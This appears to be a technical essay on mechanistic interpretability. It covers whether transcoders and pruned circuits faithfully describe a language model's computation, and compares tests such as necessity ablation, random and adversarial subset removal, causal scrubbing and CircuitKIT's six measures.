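Some researchers train a new network to stand in for part of a model, instead of selecting some of the model's own nodes. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability researchers replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can write to several later layers as well as its own. They traced how the features affect one another in this replacement model.

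Every connection in a pruned circuit exists in the full model, although the activations passing through it may differ, while a transcoder's connections are new and may not correspond to anything in the model. However, a transcoder has to predict the real output of each layer, and pruning methods are usually tested only on the final output. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that having to match each layer limits how far a transcoder can stray from the model's computation. For example, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

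Olah shows that a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism. The model in this preliminary study computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU neurons per input. A transcoder trained on random data learns the same solution. Olah then repeated one data point in the training data, with its first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0. The correct solution uses three active features for this point. Because training penalises active features, the transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this point and produces all three outputs, although the model computes them separately.

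The memorised feature gives the right answer on the repeated point but the wrong one nearby. Suppose it adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs. When all three inputs are 1, it correctly writes 1 to each output. If the first input drops to 0.9, the model's outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature writes 0.9 to all three.

This difference appears in the slopes, since each output depends on only one input in the model but on all three in the transcoder. Olah therefore penalised any difference between the transcoder's slopes and the model's. The memorised feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah does not claim that this would solve the problem in real models, where matching every slope exactly may be undesirable because neurons represent several features at once.

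Cross-layer transcoders can diverge further from the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, uses a Boolean model with a known circuit to show that they can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. For example, a two-layer model might first compute whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and then compute whether both are true. Four binary inputs give only 16 cases, so features in the first layer can detect the cases and write the final answer directly. The replacement model then gives the correct answer for every input, but its circuit leaves out the model's second step.

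Common training penalties can encourage this shortcut because they discourage active features. When a feature is already active in the first layer, having it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, and less than using another feature for the second step.

In this example the shortcut gives the correct output for every input, so no test of the outputs would detect it. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict what the model will do. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, argues that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs. Two models could both multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and a description of how one multiplies would be wrong for the other.

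The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. At least one account must be wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement does not show which, and there is no known circuit to check them against.

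## Tests the search did not optimise

A search that optimises a faithfulness score will usually return a high-scoring circuit, whether or not the circuit describes the model. Researchers therefore need other evidence. They can score the circuit on new kinds of prompt, remove parts of the network that the search left in place, or check a claim about what the circuit's parts do.

### Removing the circuit from the model

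A necessity test, like the one Marks and colleagues used, removes only the circuit from the full model. If the model can still do the task, the circuit leaves out another route, such as the second of two identical chains. The faithfulness score misses this kind of omission.

A poor circuit can still pass, because removing one indispensable edge is enough to make the model fail. Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small depends on the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. Any circuit that includes this edge should pass, even if its other edges are irrelevant.

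In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared the damage from removing a published circuit with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. Removing the IOI, Greater-Than or induction circuit did significantly more damage than removing random circuits. The induction circuit lets a small model continue a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Removing the Docstring circuit did significantly more damage only when the random circuits contained none of its edges.

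For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the circuit's activations with counterfactual ones did more damage than replacing the whole model's. The test must therefore measure more than lost information, because otherwise replacing the whole model's activations would do at least as much damage. One likely reason is that a model with everything replaced processes the counterfactual prompt, while a model with only its circuit replaced combines conflicting signals from two prompts. Replacing activations with zeros did not produce this effect. Shi and colleagues conclude that removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

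### Comparison with random circuits

Another common check is to score random circuits of the same size. In Khadka's experiments with MechRL, random circuits scored 0.00 for faithfulness on all seven tasks that the agent had not trained on. This shows that the choice of edges matters, but the check is very easy to pass. A random 500 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges will include three particular edges only about once in 270,000 draws, so it will rarely contain a working route from the prompt to the answer. Drori's circuit for the nonsense task, which was more than 95% accurate, would presumably have passed too.

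Shi and colleagues made the comparison harder by building their random circuits from complete paths between input and output, and by letting them be much larger than the circuit under test. To pass, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, at a 5% significance level. With 100 random circuits, that means beating at least 96. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges. The Docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

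Even a random circuit with 90% of the edges almost certainly lacks some that the model needs. A better control runs the same search on a network or task where it should find nothing, so that the comparison circuit is optimised too. Conmy and colleagues' reset networks and Drori's nonsense task are controls of this kind.

### Three strict tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues also tested whether six circuits have the properties that an ideal circuit would have:

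- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, they recorded whether the circuit or the full model did the task better. An ideal circuit should win about half the time, and they allowed anything from 40% to 60%. This detects a circuit that is consistently better or worse than the model, but it ignores the size of the errors. A circuit that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.
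- **Independence.** They removed the circuit and tested whether the remaining network's performance still varied with the full model's from prompt to prompt. This can reveal leftover information even when average performance has collapsed. But a circuit could also fail because some sentence templates raise or lower both scores for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.
- **Minimality.** They measured how much the output changed when they removed each edge. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those. An edge counts as unnecessary if its effect is not clearly larger than that of these irrelevant edges.

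| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The known circuits in the compiled Tracr models pass all three tests. None of the four circuits found in trained models passes the equivalence test, and the two from GPT-2 small fail all three. Removing about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, or about 20% of the IOI circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

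A pass in the first two columns means only that the test did not detect a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss real problems. The minimality test removes only one edge at a time, so every edge in a circuit with two identical chains would appear unnecessary.

### Counterexamples to completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues account for redundancy in their tests by removing sets of components K, as described at the start. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post for the 2023–24 ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, Niels and Iván show that the definitions behind these tests can give odd results. In one example, a model outputs the sum of three nodes. Node A does the whole task, and the other two always output −1 and +1. Niels and Iván use zero ablation and assume that the output is useless if only one of the two constants is present.

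| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 (full model) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | No | No | Yes |

The full model counts as minimal because removing either constant alone ruins the output. Removing both is harmless, but the definition covers only the effect of one node at a time. If an analyst treats the two constants as a single node, the full model no longer counts as minimal, although the computation is the same. Niels and Iván therefore argue that a minimality test should remove groups of nodes as well as single ones.

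The circuit with A and +1 is "incomplete", yet removing a node makes it complete. This happens because Wang and colleagues' completeness test includes the case where K is empty, which is the faithfulness test. Any unfaithful circuit therefore fails, and a researcher cannot tell from the result whether the circuit lacks something or contains something harmful.

The example works only with zero ablation, because replacing activations with averages or resampled values would preserve the constants. But the same problem occurs with those methods if the two cancelling nodes vary with the prompt, like edges C and D in the earlier four-edge network. A test that removes groups would then classify both nodes as unnecessary. That is the right result for someone who wants the smallest circuit that reproduces the output, but the circuit omits part of what the model computes.

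### Removing random or adversarial subsets

A standard faithfulness score removes everything outside the circuit at once. In a large network, a search can therefore score well by leaving out important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. To catch this, a test can remove only some of the excluded parts, choosing a different subset each time. If the excluded parts don't matter, the output should stay the same whichever ones are removed.

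If the circuit contains only A, removing both constants, or neither, gives the right output. Removing only −1 makes the output 1 too high, and removing only +1 makes it 1 too low. Removing a random half of the excluded nodes removes just one of a given pair about half the time, so testing random subsets soon reveals the cancellation. Random subsets also make it harder for a circuit to rely on layer norm amplifying a weak signal, because some of the excluded nodes still write to the residual stream.

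The circuit with A alone fails this test, although a group-based minimality test would favour it. This test requires a circuit to include cancelling parts as well as helpful ones, so it suits the goal of describing everything that affects the output.

Random draws can miss rare combinations. If a failure appears only when ten particular nodes are missing and ten others are present, a random half will produce it about once in a million draws. An adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging subset, is more likely to find it. Wang and colleagues' greedy search for the worst K was similar, but it removed parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the model.

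The adversary needs limits, or it can break a good circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose 1,000 excluded nodes each raise or lower the logit difference by 0.01, at random on each prompt. Together they have little effect, but an adversary that can choose a new subset for every prompt will remove the 500 or so that raise the logit difference, lowering it by about 5. If it has to use one subset for a batch of 100 prompts, most of the noise averages out, and the best subset lowers the logit difference by only about 0.4 per prompt.

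Researchers in parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into separately removable parts, use this restriction. They switched to training their decompositions with random ablations because simpler schemes had problems, and later moved to adversarial ablations.

Neither version detects a missing redundant path. If the circuit contains one of two identical chains, removing any part of the other has no effect.

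### How one kind of ablation misses a redundant cause

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* explains this failure with logic gates. Suppose two nodes, A1 and A2, each send a third node a signal that is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. The third node can act as an OR gate, which is active if at least one signal is 1, an AND gate, which is active only if both are, or an ADDER gate, which adds the signals.

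| Signals with their original value | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 (original run) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A2 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither (counterfactual run) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most searches start from the original run and replace signals, which the paper calls noising. Replacing A1 changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate. ACDC therefore finds only one of the OR gate's two causes, and EAP finds neither, as with the redundant edges in the earlier four-edge network.

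Denoising restores signals in the counterfactual run instead. This finds both inputs to an OR gate but misses those to an AND gate, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example.

The paper runs both the noising and denoising searches and compares the results. It classes edges that only noising finds as AND edges, those that only denoising finds as OR edges, and those that both find as ADDER edges. On IOI, the OR edges into a node almost always come from components with the same function, while AND edges usually come from components with different functions. This is expected if OR gates connect backups.

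A circuit found by combining both directions was about as faithful as an ordinary one of the same size on three tasks in GPT-2 small, and removing it did more damage. The combined circuit also varied less between random seeds. With Edge Pruning on IOI and 1,000-edge circuits, two runs differed by about 90 fewer edges on average. The reduction was about 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP.

The scheme cannot represent every relationship, and the paper mentions exclusive or (XOR) as one exception. Combinations of gates can also make both searches miss a cause. If a node computes (A1 OR A2) AND A3, replacing A1 alone in the original run changes nothing because A2 is still active. Restoring A1 alone in the counterfactual run also changes nothing because A3 is still 0. The two searches also need to return circuits of similar size. Otherwise, many ADDER edges will appear in only one circuit and be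 mistaken for AND or OR edges.

### Testing what a component means

The tests so far check a claim that consists only of a set of nodes or edges. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing also needs an interpretation of which prompt features each component responds to. The experimenter replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt that shares those features, then checks whether the behaviour persists.

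Suppose someone claims that one of the IOI circuit's heads signals only whether the first or the second name is repeated. Then replacing the head's activation on "John and Mary … John" with its activation on "Alice and Bob … Alice", where the first name is also repeated, should not change the logit difference. If the replacement lowers it, the head must be carrying something else that matters, such as the name itself. An ordinary faithfulness test would not reveal this, because it lets the head pass on everything it computes.

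In the full procedure, the experimenter works backwards from the output and applies the same rule to each component's inputs, taking anything the interpretation treats as irrelevant from a random prompt. A circuit whose nodes changed role because of pruning would probably fail, since the excluded nodes now have ordinary, varying activations instead of the zeros that produced the new roles.

A pass means little if the interpretation is vague. For example, the claim that every component depends on the whole prompt always passes, because the only equivalent prompt is the original. Effects that the interpretation leaves out can also cancel out when averaged. An automated search returns only a list of edges, so a person has to work out what those edges do before running the test.

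### Combining several checks

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Seth, Gosalia and colleagues present CircuitKIT, a software library that reports six measures, which they call pillars.

| Pillar | What it computes | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Normalised score with counterfactual activations outside the circuit | The circuit lacks information that differs between the prompts |
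| Ablation | The same score with zeros or averages | The circuit depends on signals that counterfactual prompts preserve |
| Stability | Overlap between circuits found on different samples | The edges or nodes depend on the sample |
| Robustness | Change in the patching score on altered prompts | The circuit depends on the wording or on one kind of counterfactual |
| Baselines | Performance compared with random or large-weight components | Any selection of that size would do as well |
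| Generalisation | Score on a related task divided by the original score | The circuit is too specific to its task |

None of the six tests removes the circuit from the full model, tries different subsets of the excluded parts, or compares what a node does in the circuit with what it does in the full model. A circuit could therefore pass all six and still leave out a redundant path or contain nodes that play a different role than they do in the full model.

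The measures can disagree sharply, as the table shows for IOI in GPT-2 small. The last column shows how many of 15 attention heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit appear among each method's 15 top-ranked nodes.

| Method | Patching | Ablation (zeros) | Known heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP, which adapts the path used by EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
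| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

Contextual decomposition, the method Hsu and colleagues used, scores well on both measures of faithfulness but finds none of the known heads. This does not prove its circuit wrong, because 12 of its top 15 nodes are MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact and did not analyse. But a reader could not tell from the two scores alone that the circuit differs so much from the published one.

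The disagreement was more worrying for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with counterfactual ones, it recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and benign requests. When they were replaced with zeros, its normalised score was −2.61, and it favoured complying with harmful requests.

Some pillars are easy to satisfy with large circuits. On Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits keep 70% of the nodes. Their average overlap across three samples was 0.83 for IOI and 0.80 for Greater-Than, but two random selections of 70% of the nodes would overlap by about 0.54.

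Seth and colleagues also used ten methods of ranking components, including several circuit searches, to choose which 30% of a Llama model's components to remove permanently. Methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy on a question-answering benchmark, with a correlation of −0.78. However, making a model smaller is a different goal from describing it, and the researchers warn that the correlation comes from one model and one task.

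MechRL has fewer validity checks. Besides testing necessity and comparing the agent's circuits with random ones, Khadka counts how many of the components named in earlier studies appear in them. Across six tasks, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components. This is evidence that the agent did not miss the known mechanism, but the count does not penalise extra components. The 628-edge circuit for gendered pronouns, for example, is large enough to include at least one edge from every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small.

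### Checks as new targets

Khadka keeps these checks out of the agent's reward so that the agent cannot learn to satisfy them directly. The separation is only partial, because the necessity test uses the same kind of replacement and the same KL-based score as the reward. Comparing the circuit with components that people have identified is a more independent test, but it works only for tasks someone has already studied.

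The logic-gate study took the other approach and added a second term to the search objective. This term starts with the counterfactual prompt, restores every edge outside the circuit to its original value, and penalises any change in the output. In an OR gate, a circuit with only A1 scores badly because A2 returns to 1 and activates the gate, so the search has to include both A1 and A2.

This is almost the same as removing the circuit from the model, since the circuit's edges carry counterfactual signals and all the others carry original ones. The study then measured completeness by removing the circuit, so the combined search did better on that test partly because it had optimised nearly the same quantity. The smaller variation between random seeds is more independent evidence, because the search did not optimise for it.

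Once a check enters the objective, it becomes a target and provides less evidence about the finished circuit. Adding it can still help, because a test kept outside the search can reject a bad circuit but cannot help the search find a better one. The second term changed which edges the search selected and made it less likely to return circuits with only half of an OR gate.

Optimising a test is easiest to justify when the test is hard to pass for the wrong reasons. If a score always removes everything outside the circuit, a circuit can score well just because the effects of the excluded parts cancel when all of them are removed together. When the score removes random subsets instead, a circuit is much less likely to score well across thousands of combinations unless the excluded parts have little effect. Drawing a new subset at each step takes no more runs than removing everything, so this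 test can be part of training. An adversarial test takes more computation because it has to search for its subset.

Even a strong objective misses some errors, so researchers still need a different kind of test. After a search with random subsets, for example, they could compare each node's activations in the circuit and the full model, or use the circuit to predict a mistake the model will make on new inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. Running the same score on fresh prompts from the same template would add much less.

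A held-out test also loses value if researchers use it repeatedly to choose between circuits. If 5% of bad circuits pass by chance, about five of every 100 searches that find only bad circuits will produce one that passes. Researchers who report one of those five should also report how many searches they ran, or check the circuit with another test that they did not use to choose it.
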